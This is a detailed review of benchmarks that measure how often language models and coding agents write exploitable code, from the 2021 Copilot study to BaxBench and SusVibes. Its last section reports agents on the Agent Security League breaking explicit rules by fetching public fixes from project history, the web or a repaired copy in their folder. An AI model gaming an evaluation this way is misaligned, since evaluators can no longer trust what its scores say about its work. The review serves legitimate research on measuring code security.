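# What secure code generation benchmarks have found: CyberSecEval, BaxBench and others

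## The first tests of generated code, 2021 to 2023: SecurityEval and LLMSecEval

Researchers use secure code generation benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks, to measure how often a language model writes code that an attacker could exploit. Large language models learn from text that includes published source code, and can turn a description or an unfinished file into a program. General coding benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, measure only whether the program does what the task requires. Systematic work on security began in 2021 with a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The first reusable datasets, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, followed in 2022 and 2023.

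Code needs a separate security test because it can work as intended and still be open to attack. For example, a web page might ask for a visitor's name and display "Hello" followed by the name. Code that copies the typed text straight into the page works for everyone who types a name. But a web page also contains instructions for the browser, and the browser can't distinguish the site owner's instructions from any that someone typed in place of a name. It will run both for whoever opens the page. The code can prevent this by converting special characters into harmless text before displaying them. With or without this step, the code passes a functional test that enters a name and checks for the greeting.

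Specialists call this type of mistake a weakness. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a numbered catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. The unfiltered greeting is an example of CWE-79, cross-site scripting. In CWE-89, SQL injection, a user's text ends up inside a database command, and CWE-798 covers passwords that a programmer wrote into the source code. The catalogue is a tree in which broad entries contain narrower ones, so a single faulty line can fall under several numbers.

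The two ways to look for weaknesses automatically are static analysis and exploit tests. Static analysis checks source code for known insecure patterns without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how the tools differ in depth: Bandit runs a set of security checks over the syntax of a Python program, Semgrep matches written rules against the code, and CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow a piece of data from one function to another. An exploit test runs the generated program and attacks it to see whether a weakness can be exploited. This gives stronger evidence, but someone has to get the program running and prepare an attack for each task. The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023 relied on static analysis and on people reading the code, and exploit tests came later.

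The simplest score is the insecure-code rate, the share of generated samples in which a checker finds a weakness, whether or not the code works. The measured rate depends on the checker's accuracy, which is described by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are vulnerable and a tool flags 20, of which 15 are vulnerable. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%, and the measured insecure-code rate is 20% when the true rate is 50%.

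### The Copilot study

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code in the editor as the programmer types. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, wrote 89 scenarios, most of them unfinished programs that a careless completion would make insecure. They collected 1,689 completed programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable. The main experiment used 54 scenarios covering 18 weaknesses from MITRE's top 25, and 44% of its programs were vulnerable (477 of 1,084). The rate was 50% in C and 38% in Python. One scenario was a greeting page like the one above. Copilot's fourth-ranked suggestion filtered the visitor's text before inserting it, but its third-ranked suggestion did not.

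The 40% became the field's most familiar number, but it comes from tasks that the researchers chose because they invite mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure. Pearce and colleagues also checked only for the one weakness that each scenario targeted, counted doubtful completions as not vulnerable, and tested neither whether the code worked nor whether an attacker could exploit it. In a side experiment, the surrounding code strongly affected the results. The researchers took a database task where 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable and added a safely written database function elsewhere in the file, after which none of the 18 new completions was vulnerable. When they added an unsafe function instead, 17 of 18 were vulnerable.

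### SecurityEval

The Copilot scenarios were used to study one product. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) of the University of Notre Dame aimed to give researchers a test they could run on any code generator. They assembled 130 Python samples covering 75 types of weakness. They adapted 36 from CodeQL's documentation, 34 from the rule descriptions of the software company SonarSource, 11 from the CWE catalogue and 4 from the Copilot study. They wrote the remaining 45 themselves, mainly to cover weaknesses that the other sources left out. Each sample has a partial program for the model to complete and an example of an insecure completion.

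The dataset covers 75 weaknesses but has only one sample for 46 of them, so it can support an overall rate but hardly any conclusions about how a model handles a particular weakness. According to *LLMSecCode* (2024), the dataset has shrunk slightly to 121 available samples covering 69 weaknesses, which is why later studies give those numbers.

To demonstrate the dataset, Siddiq and Santos ran all 130 prompts through Copilot and InCoder, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters. They checked the output for the weakness each prompt targeted, using CodeQL, Bandit and their own manual review of every sample.

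| Model (2022) | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 of 130 (18%) | 14 of 130 (11%) | 96 of 130 (74%) |
| InCoder | 20 of 130 (15%) | 12 of 130 (9%) | 88 of 130 (68%) |

Both models are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than the gap between the tools' results and the manual review. On the same 130 pieces of Copilot code, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% and the two researchers found it in 73.84%. Even if all 24 of CodeQL's flags were correct, it caught only a quarter of the 96 cases the researchers found. Bandit caught at most about 15%.

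The gap probably has several causes. A static tool can report only the weaknesses it has rules for, and much of the dataset exists because other sources, including CodeQL's documentation, had no example of the weakness. Some of the difference may also come from how alarms were counted. The automated count included an alarm only if its CWE number matched the prompt's, but the CWE catalogue is a tree, so a tool can flag the right line under a neighbouring number. The human count is also open to dispute. It rests on the judgement of the dataset's two creators, and people reading short snippets have to decide how to treat calls to code they cannot see. Pearce and colleagues marked such cases as safe, but a stricter reader would have judged more of the same programs vulnerable.

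Still, no plausible correction closes a fourfold difference. On any dataset, an insecure-code rate from static analysis alone depends on both the model and the tool. If Siddiq and Santos had published only the CodeQL column, readers would have concluded that Copilot wrote insecure code in fewer than one in five risky situations. Multiplying other such rates by four would not correct them, because the share of insecure code a tool misses changes with the tool, its rules and the mix of weaknesses in the tasks. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite the same two figures to explain why they judge code by running it.

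Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. Copilot did slightly worse than InCoder in all three columns, and Siddiq and Santos suggested that automated checks could be used to compare two systems quickly. That works as long as the tool misses a similar share of each model's mistakes, since a model whose mistakes take forms the tool's rules don't cover will look safer than it is.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) ran a larger check of the tools in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. They took 108 tasks from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval and ten programs for each, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had criticised and revised its own code before the check. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and a second independently read 108 of them, with very high agreement. The reviewers found the targeted weakness in 39% of the programs. CodeQL flagged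 20%, with a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. Semgrep flagged 40%, close to the human figure, but its recall was only 0.54 and its precision 0.52. Its total was close because it missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs and raised about as many false alarms. A static analyzer's overall rate can therefore also be roughly right by accident, even when it misclassifies many programs. Counting only the cases on which both tools agreed raised precision to 0.76 and lowered recall to 0.30.

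### LLMSecEval

SecurityEval's prompts are pieces of code. By 2023 people were increasingly asking models for programs in plain English, and Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) at Hamburg University of Technology built *LLMSecEval*, a dataset of such requests. They based the requests on programs that Copilot had produced for the 54 main scenarios of the 2021 study, taking the three highest-ranked functional programs for each scenario, 162 in total. OpenAI's Codex, the family of models on which Copilot was based, then described each program in English.

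Two of the researchers reviewed the descriptions by hand and discarded those that were empty, consisted largely of code or didn't explain what the program did, which left 150. They removed mentions of vulnerabilities and language-specific terms from these, then added a request to generate code at the start of each. The prompts cover 18 of the top 25 weaknesses of 2021. Of the original programs, 83 were in Python and 67 in C, and 85 of the 150 were vulnerable.

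Removing the warnings from a description does not always remove the flaw. In the paper's worked example, a page that forwards visitors to another address, the cleaned-up description still specifies the loose address check that made the original program insecure. A model that follows the description faithfully will reproduce the weakness. Such a prompt therefore tests whether the model will depart from an insecure specification without being warned about it, rather than whether the model is careless.

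The researchers wrote a secure reference solution in Python for each prompt, mostly by hand, so that reviewers can compare a model's answer with a version of the same program that avoids the weakness. They checked these solutions with CodeQL, but given the tool's recall on SecurityEval, a clean report is only modest assurance that the code is secure. The researchers' care in writing the solutions probably counts for more.

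LLMSecEval is mainly a dataset. Its creators built a small application that sends the prompts to GPT-3 or Codex and scans the answers with CodeQL, but they published no vulnerability rates. The results came from the many people who used it later. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed the papers on secure code generation published by leading software engineering venues in 2025 and listed nine, five of which used LLMSecEval, SecurityEval or both.

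The Hamburg group published one early set of results in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024). It gave its 150 prompts to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4, asked for Python, and scanned the valid programs with Bandit. With plain prompts, Bandit reported an average of 0.595 weaknesses per program for GPT-3, 0.586 for GPT-3.5 and 0.756 for GPT-4. One program can contain several weaknesses, so these averages don't show what share of programs were insecure. GPT-4 also wrote longer programs than GPT-3, about 17 lines on average against 11, and had fewer weaknesses per line of code, 0.049 against 0.103. Adding an instruction to write secure code lowered the count per program for all three models. The simplest version, which added only the word "secure", lowered GPT-4's count to 0.662.

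*The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026), a later study using the dataset, has the same measurement problem. It ran the original 150 prompts on three open models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2, and asked for each program in Python, Java and C. It counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, with its default rules, reported any weakness. By that measure, 37% to 41% of the Python programs were vulnerable, depending on the model, as were 6% to 10% of the Java programs and 5 of the 442 C programs.

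Cicalese and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the languages themselves and to the complexity of the programs, but the rate of about 1% for C more likely reflects what the default rules can detect than how safely the three models write C. C leaves memory management to the programmer, which often leads to errors, and half of the C completions were vulnerable in the 2021 study from which these prompts derive. The models had changed since then, and many of the tasks describe web applications, which few people would write in C, but the checking had changed too. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL to check for one known weakness per scenario, wrote their own queries where the built-in ones fell short, and judged some scenarios by hand. Even so, they warned that CodeQL has trouble determining the size of memory buffers, which a checker needs to know to catch many of the typical mistakes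 in C.

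## CyberSecEval: Meta's insecure-code rates from 2023 on

In December 2023, Meta released CyberSecEval, which has 3,832 prompts that test whether a model writes insecure code. SecurityEval has 130 prompts and LLMSecEval has 150, most of them written or edited by hand, while CyberSecEval automates nearly every step of creating the prompts and grading the responses. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, used it to test seven models from three families: Meta's general-purpose Llama 2, Meta's Code Llama for programming, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests.

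### How Meta built the tests

CyberSecEval is built on Meta's Insecure Code Detector, a static analyzer with 189 rules for detecting 50 weaknesses in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. The rules use Semgrep, Weggli (a similar tool for C and C++) or plain text patterns. The detector can therefore check code fragments and code with syntax errors, which language models often produce and many analyzers can't parse.

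Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code and used the lines it flagged to build two kinds of task. In the completion task, the model receives the ten lines before the flagged line and continues from there. In the instruction task, a language model describes the flagged line and its surroundings in English, and the model under test writes a program from that description. The detector then checks the answer, and the model passes if no rule matches.

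The tasks come from real software, but only from places where the detector flagged a programmer's code. Like the Copilot scenarios of 2021, they measure how often a model writes insecure code in risky situations, not in everyday use. The ten lines of context may also push the model towards the original mistake, since Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot tended to follow the patterns in the surrounding code.

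The detector also looks for insecure practices rather than proven vulnerabilities. A C function that copies text without checking its length is bad practice even in a program where the text always fits. Bhatt and colleagues make this distinction when they describe the detector, but write in their summary that models suggested "vulnerable code" 30% of the time, a stronger claim than the method supports.

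### Correcting the 30% for the detector's errors

To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand, 400 in all. They found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, and these two figures allow a correction. Out of every 100 answers the detector flags 30, and 96% of those, or 28.8, are really insecure. The 28.8 make up only 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total is about 36.5:

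true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall = 0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.365

The calculation assumes that the labelled answers are typical of the whole test and that Meta labelled them correctly. A stricter reviewer would have found more insecure answers, which would lower the recall and raise the corrected rate. The recall is also estimated from only the insecure answers among the 400, probably about 150, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 34% to 40%. The correction is more reliable for the average than for any single model, because the detector may miss more of one model's mistakes than another's.

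Every CyberSecEval task comes from a line that one of the detector's own rules had matched, so the most likely mistake on each task is one the detector has a rule for. It would probably miss more in other code, so its 79% recall isn't directly comparable with CodeQL's on SecurityEval, where CodeQL found at most a quarter of what human reviewers found. The 36.5% can't be assumed to hold for other tasks either.

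### Do more capable models write less secure code?

Bhatt and colleagues found that models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often. The pattern held for both kinds of task and within individual languages. They proposed that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure practices in it. This is plausible but hard to check. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to explore the question.

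Complete counts for four of the models fit the claim that more capable models write insecure code more often. Over all 3,832 prompts, the detector flagged 30% of the answers from Code Llama 13B, 32% from Code Llama 34B, 34% from GPT-3.5 and 38% from GPT-4. In the text of their paper, however, Bhatt and colleagues give Code Llama 34B a failure rate of only 25%, below the average for all seven models, although they call it the most capable coding model they tested. The two figures for Code Llama 34B differ by about 7 points, more than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the list, so the small differences between models deserve little weight.

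Seven models would be a small sample even if the measurements were perfect. The three families differ in size, training data, how much of that data was code, and how their developers tuned them to follow instructions, so comparing GPT-4 with Code Llama mixes the effects of all these differences. Comparisons within a family isolate the effect of size better, and the counts do rise with size there, but there are only a handful of such pairs.

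A bigger problem is that a model can pass without completing the task. If it leaves out the risky operation or returns an empty function, the detector has nothing to flag. Suppose two models make an insecure choice in 40% of the programs that do what the task asks, but the first produces such a program 90% of the time and the second only 60%. If the failed attempts contain nothing to flag, a perfect detector would report rates of 36% and 24%, and the second model would look much safer only because it fails more often.

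Bhatt and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that models producing unusable code might do well on the security score, so they added a measure of code quality for context. They used BLEU, a machine-translation metric for how far two texts share the same sequences of words, to compare each answer with the original open-source code behind the task. Models with higher BLEU scores generally had higher insecure-code rates, which is the main evidence for the claim about capability.

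BLEU scores don't settle whether weaker models pass the security test by writing unusable code. BLEU can expose an empty or garbled answer, but two programs can share most of their text when only one of them works, and a correct program can be worded quite differently from the original. The original is also the code that the detector flagged, so a model that reproduces it closely earns a high BLEU score and fails the security test, while a model that replaces the unsafe line with a safe one loses some overlap. Part of the link between "quality" and insecurity is therefore built into the measurement. If weaker models do pass by writing unusable code, that would also make low quality and low insecurity occur together.

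Memorization could add to the effect, since larger models usually memorize more of their training text. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test code in training, and they record which repository each case came from so that developers can exclude it. On the completion task, a model that has memorized the original file will tend to reproduce the original insecure line, so the result reflects memorization more than how the model would write new code.

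The 2023 results show that capable models of the time often reproduced insecure practices, and that better coding ability didn't by itself prevent this. But they are only weak evidence that greater coding ability made the code less secure.

### Versions 2, 3 and 4

Meta has kept the insecure-code tests through three further releases but has focused most of its new work on other areas. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) left the tests unchanged and reported no new rates. The suites also test whether models help with cyberattacks and whether they obey hostile instructions hidden in their input (prompt injection).

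*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported new rates in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. It tested Meta's Llama 3 models and competitors including GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4.

| Model (July 2024) | Completing code | Following an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 30.55% | 38.57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.84% | 35.24% |

The difference on the completion task is small enough to be due to chance. Wan and colleagues reported that the pattern of 2023 had continued, this time describing it by size, with models that have more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) producing more insecure code. Llama 3 8B, the smallest in the family, had a lower rate than the 405B version. This is a better comparison than most from 2023 because the models belong to one family, but the tests still didn't check whether the smaller model's code worked.

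OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. The 2023 tests flagged GPT-4's code in 36% of completion tasks and 40% of instruction tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo did better on both. Unless Meta changed the detector's rules in between, the newer model wrote less of the code that those rules catch. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison can't show the effect of parameter count, but it is evidence against a general rule that stronger models write less secure code.

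Wan and colleagues recommended that developers reduce the risk with Code Shield, a filter that blocks insecure code before it reaches the user. Code Shield uses the same Insecure Code Detector that scores the benchmark, so a filtered model would score very well almost by definition. That score would not reflect the mistakes that the detector's rules miss, which by Meta's own labelling are about a fifth of the total on these tasks. Wan and colleagues warn that the filter won't catch everything and advise developers to run other static and dynamic checks.

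CyberSecEval 4 followed in April 2025. Meta (2025) presented it as a suite for defensive uses of AI. Its main addition was AutoPatchBench, which tests whether AI systems can repair 136 known flaws in real C and C++ projects. This is a different skill from avoiding flaws while writing new code. In its documentation, Meta still describes how to run the completion and instruction tests but gives no new insecure-code rates. The latest rates in Meta's series are therefore from July 2024, for models that are now several generations old.

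### Outside criticism

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024), who built the rival benchmark *SECCODEPLT*, question CyberSecEval's test cases. They argue that much of the extracted code is irrelevant to security or not vulnerable, because the detector raises false alarms and a few lines cut out of a project often lack the context needed to tell whether they are dangerous. They also found that some of the machine-written descriptions were inaccurate, so a model that follows them writes code unrelated to the original weakness.

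The charge of false alarms is compatible with Meta's precision of 96%, because Meta's labellers asked whether an answer contained an insecure practice, while Yang and colleagues ask whether the code is vulnerable in its context. Code can contain an insecure practice without being vulnerable. If Yang and colleagues are right about context, the corrected figure of 36.5% still holds as an estimate of insecure practices, but the share of answers that an attacker could exploit may be much lower.

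Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) of Columbia University call the specifications in CyberSecEval and SecurityEval unclear and impractical. They also object that neither benchmark assesses both whether the code works and whether it is secure.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of the danger of testing security alone. It applied the method for steering models towards secure code that accompanies the *CodeGuard+* benchmark to the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Before, the model wrote a working program with a vulnerability. Afterwards it wrote only an import and the first line of a function, which would pass every security test. A developer who used CyberSecEval alone to measure such a method could mistake the loss of the program for an improvement in security.

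Yang and colleagues also disagree with Meta about model size. They found that larger models tended to be less risky on their own benchmark, which runs most of the generated code against functional and security tests. They tested only four models, so their finding is no safer to generalise than Meta's. Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement. Their security test counts code that crashes as insecure, whereas CyberSecEval passes a broken program if it contains no flagged pattern. A weak model's broken code can therefore make it look more secure on CyberSecEval than on their benchmark.

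People still use CyberSecEval despite these problems, as it takes few resources to run and covers more languages than most alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation for its own testing software, includes the insecure-code test. The evaluation platform *aiXamine* (2025) uses the same tasks with Code Shield as the judge, so one detector is again used both to select the tasks and to mark the answers. *CAT-RAG* (2026), which presents a method for giving models relevant security guidance while they write code, uses 1,066 of the prompts as its main test. To check that the safer programs still worked, it also uses HumanEval and CodeGuard+, which pairs security checks with functional tests.

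## BaxBench and other tests that attack working code, 2025 to 2026

Because CyberSecEval scores only security, a model can improve its result by failing at the task. The main new benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 avoid this by running each program, checking that it works, and testing whether it is secure.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *CWEval* that security and function should be tested on the same code. Researchers had often measured security on one benchmark and function on another, such as HumanEval. But general coding tasks are mostly algorithm puzzles that rarely involve files, databases or text from untrusted sources. A model that has learned to avoid such operations can therefore score well on both benchmarks and still be of little use where security matters.

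Peng and colleagues found a likely example in SafeCoder, a method of training models to write safer code. Its developers had tested function and security separately and found much safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval, 31% of the programs written by Meta's CodeLlama 7B worked without SafeCoder training, and 15% worked with it. The share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. Slightly more than half of the working programs were insecure, both with and without the training.

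CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 weaknesses in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task describes what the function should do without mentioning security. One set of tests checks that the function works. Another runs it on a hostile input and checks for a bad outcome, such as altered data, an illegal memory access or a run that doesn't finish in time. Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to every task: a secure one that passes all the tests, and an insecure one that works but fails a security test. These solutions show that each task can be solved securely and that the tests can distinguish secure code from insecure code.

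In these benchmarks, code counts as working if it passes the functional tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues prefer to call such code "functionally plausible", because passing tests doesn't prove a program correct. The secure-and-working rate is the share of all samples that pass both the functional and the security tests. On CWEval, GPT-4o had a working rate of 81% and a secure-and-working rate of 50%.

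In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for making generated code safer, SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec, on 180 Python tasks from the CodeSecEval dataset. They counted a program as secure and working only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o acting as a judge and the dataset's own tests all approved it. Static analyzers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times compared with this standard, and 37% to 60% of the programs they rated secure didn't work. Broken code can explain only part of the difference, since removing 60% of the programs would lower the rate by a factor of 2.5. The rest must come from the additional security checks, and a single false alarm from any of them could fail a sound program.

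### BaxBench

In February 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich, the company LogicStar.ai and other institutions released *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), in which models write whole applications instead of single functions like those in CWEval. The tasks are to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests. Anyone on the internet, including attackers, can send requests to a backend.

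BaxBench has 28 scenarios, such as a calculator, a forum and a shopping cart. The model has to build each one in 14 frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for web applications, across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. For each task, the model receives a formal specification of the requests the application must answer and returns the complete code. The benchmark then runs the application in an isolated environment and sends it ordinary requests to check that it works, followed by attacks that security experts prepared for that scenario. Some attacks use only requests, while others inspect the application's files and database afterwards for problems such as badly protected passwords. The same tests work for all 14 frameworks because they don't depend on how the code is written. They cover 13 types of weakness, with an average of 3.3 per scenario.

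Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. OpenAI's o1 wrote working code most often (62% of the time), and its o3-mini most often wrote code that was both working and secure (37%). The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the first two.

| Model (2025) | Working | Secure and working | Gap (points) | Working programs that were exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% | 31 | 50% |
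| OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 24 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% | 21 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 34% | 22 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 23 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 9% | 13 | 59% |

o1 produced working applications for 62% of the 392 tasks, or about 243. The attacks succeeded against about half of these, leaving about 122 that were both working and secure, or 31% of all tasks. The functionality-security gap is the working rate minus the secure-and-working rate, here 62 − 31 = 31 points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working applications that fail the security tests, here 31 ÷ 62 = 50%.

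The two measures can rank models differently. Llama 3.3 70B has the smallest gap in the table, but only because it wrote so few working programs. Of those, 59% were exploitable. Across all the models, about half of the working programs were exploitable, although the rate was just under 40% for three of the four strongest models.

Models did worse in less popular languages and in more complex frameworks. For example, o1 wrote fewer working applications with Rust's Actix and PHP's Lumen than with the Python, Go and JavaScript frameworks where it did best, and a larger share of the working ones were exploitable. Vero and colleagues read 20 of o1's broken programs and found that they often returned the wrong response code or format, mishandled files or didn't compile.

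### Security reminders

Vero and colleagues also tested whether a security reminder in the prompt helps. The general version told the model to follow security best practices. The specific version, which they call the oracle reminder, listed the weaknesses to avoid in that scenario. They consider it unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness, and use it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve. They published exact figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks:

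| Reminder | Working | Secure and working | Working programs that were exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 39% |
| General | 45.5% | 34.5% | 24% |
| Specific | 41.0% | 35.4% | 14% |

The specific reminder raised the share of secure, working applications by only 2.5 points, although the last column makes the reminders look very effective. Working but insecure applications fell by 15.1 points, from 20.7% of all tasks to 5.6%, while broken ones rose by 12.6 points. In net terms, about five-sixths of the reduction in insecure applications came from applications that no longer worked. This still has some value, because a developer is more likely to notice a broken application than an insecure one.

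Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, benefited more from the reminders. The general reminder considerably raised the secure-and-working rates of o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and reminders reduced the functionality of their code less than that of other models' code. Letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet run and revise its code as an agent helped mainly when the prompt also included the specific reminder; its secure-and-working rate then reached 39.0%. Without a reminder, the agent wrote more working programs than the model alone, but no more secure ones.

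Results from other benchmarks are also mixed. On CWEval, a one-sentence general reminder raised GPT-4o mini's secure-and-working rate from 45% to 48% with almost no loss of function, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 40% to 37%. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models general security guidelines for 105 tasks from real Java projects. The guidelines didn't reliably prevent weaknesses and often led to code that didn't compile. They judged security with CodeQL and a panel of language models instead of attacks, so their security evidence is weaker than BaxBench's.

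### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that an application is insecure, whatever its code looks like. For example, a test can plant a random value in a file that the application should never reveal, then check whether the attack retrieves it. A failed attack shows only that those inputs didn't work. Other inputs might succeed, or the program might have a weakness that nobody tested for. The secure-and-working rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of programs that are really secure and working.

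Vero and colleagues compared their attacks with Snyk Code, a commercial static analyzer, on 237 working programs written by o1. Snyk missed 64 programs that the attacks broke and flagged 25 that they did not. A manual review of those 25 found 16 false alarms, 2 debatable cases and 7 programs with real weaknesses. By this comparison the attacks missed little, but Snyk overlooked too much to be a good check on what else they might have missed.

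In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on BaxBench, used GPT-5 to write new tests and attacks for the original 28 scenarios. The new attacks marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the experts' attacks had, often because they tried more variants or covered additional weaknesses. The researchers read all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound, so most of the extra solutions marked insecure probably are, even though they passed BaxBench's original attacks.

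Von Arx and colleagues also found that BaxBench may overcount insecure programs. Attacks that try to exhaust a server's memory or processing power (CWE-400) often succeeded only because the specification had set no limit on the volume of data, and it is debatable whether such a program is insecure. The 2025 BaxBench results include these attacks, but Von Arx and colleagues left them out of their main results.

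Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best BaxBench result in a 2026 conference paper: 81% of its programs worked, and 60% worked and were also secure. About a quarter of its working programs were therefore exploitable. On 40 new scenarios, which GPT-5 wrote along with their tests, 83% of the model's programs worked, but only 36% worked and were also secure. The working rate hardly changed, so the new applications were evidently no harder for the model to get working. More thorough attacks probably explain much of the drop in security, though the new scenarios also have more functions to attack.

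*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports a small test from October 2026 that used BaxBench's 28 scenarios in FastAPI, a popular Python framework. Without a security reminder, 26 of the 28 applications worked, but only 17 of those also withstood the attacks.

### Adding features to existing software

In BaxBench, models write applications from scratch, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. They increasingly leave this to coding agents, which can search a project's files, run commands and revise their own work. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on such changes. It is named after "vibe coding", the practice of describing what you want and accepting an agent's code with little review.

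SusVibes builds each task from a vulnerability that the developers of an open-source Python project fixed and added tests for. Starting from the version before the fix, one agent deletes the vulnerable feature and writes a request for it that doesn't mention the security risk. The agent under test then has to rebuild the feature. The original vulnerable code must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the developers' fix must pass both. The first release had 200 tasks covering 77 types of weakness, and the current version has 186 tasks covering 79. On average, a project has 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 175 of them.

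The agent that most often wrote working code was Claude Sonnet 4 running in a program called SWE-agent. Its solutions worked 57.0% of the time and were both working and secure 11.8% of the time, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one case, it wrote a password check that returned early in some situations, which would let an outsider tell from the response time which usernames existed.

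Like the Copilot scenarios and CyberSecEval, SusVibes tests risky situations rather than everyday coding, and it is built so that the original programmers would score zero. Most of its security tests come from the projects' developers, and a test written for one fix can reject a different but equally safe solution. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that were too narrow, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

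Naming the weakness to avoid helped only slightly. With the standard prompt, which included a general security reminder, the agent's secure-and-working rate was 11.8% and its working rate was 57.0%. When the researchers also told it which weakness to avoid, the secure-and-working rate rose to 15.1%, or about six more tasks, and the working rate fell to 55.4%. When they had it identify the likely weaknesses itself, the rates were 14.5% and 50.0%.

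### The Agent Security League

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for software developers, has used SusVibes since April 2026 for a public ranking of coding agents called the Agent Security League. It advertises one of its tools on the ranking's page, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code. However, the tasks come from Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers also found low security scores.

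Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations of agent software and model in June 2026. The table shows four of them, with the last column calculated from the other two rates.

| Agent software and model | Working | Secure and working | Working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
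| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |

Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the highest security score, but its lead over Codex with the same model could be due to chance, since Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* report gives the scores an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points. Two combinations had the same working rate of 84.9%, but the one with GPT-5.5 produced secure, working code about twice as often as the one with Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, and a purely functional benchmark would not have shown it. According to the software company blog Hyrax (2026), Endor Labs also tested Claude Fable 5 on 10 June and found that 59.8% of its solutions worked and 19.0% were both working and secure.

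These scores already include a substantial correction for rule violations. The fixes behind the tasks are public, and the league's instructions forbid agents to retrieve them from the project's history, from the web or in any other way. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reported 182 confirmed violations across 17 combinations. In 137 of these violations, the model had apparently memorized the fix during training. The evidence was text that an agent was unlikely to produce independently, such as long comments reproduced word for word or the official identifier of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned. In six cases, the agent found a repaired copy of the software elsewhere in its working folder. Most of the others involved the project's history or the web.

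The correction changed the top of the ranking. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.8 had initially led, with code that was both secure and working 24.7% of the time, but its rate fell to 20.7%. The same model in Anthropic's own Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Some of the changes came from fixing the scoring, which had allowed a set number of failed tests instead of checking which tests failed. That fix raised some agents' scores, and Codex with GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points.

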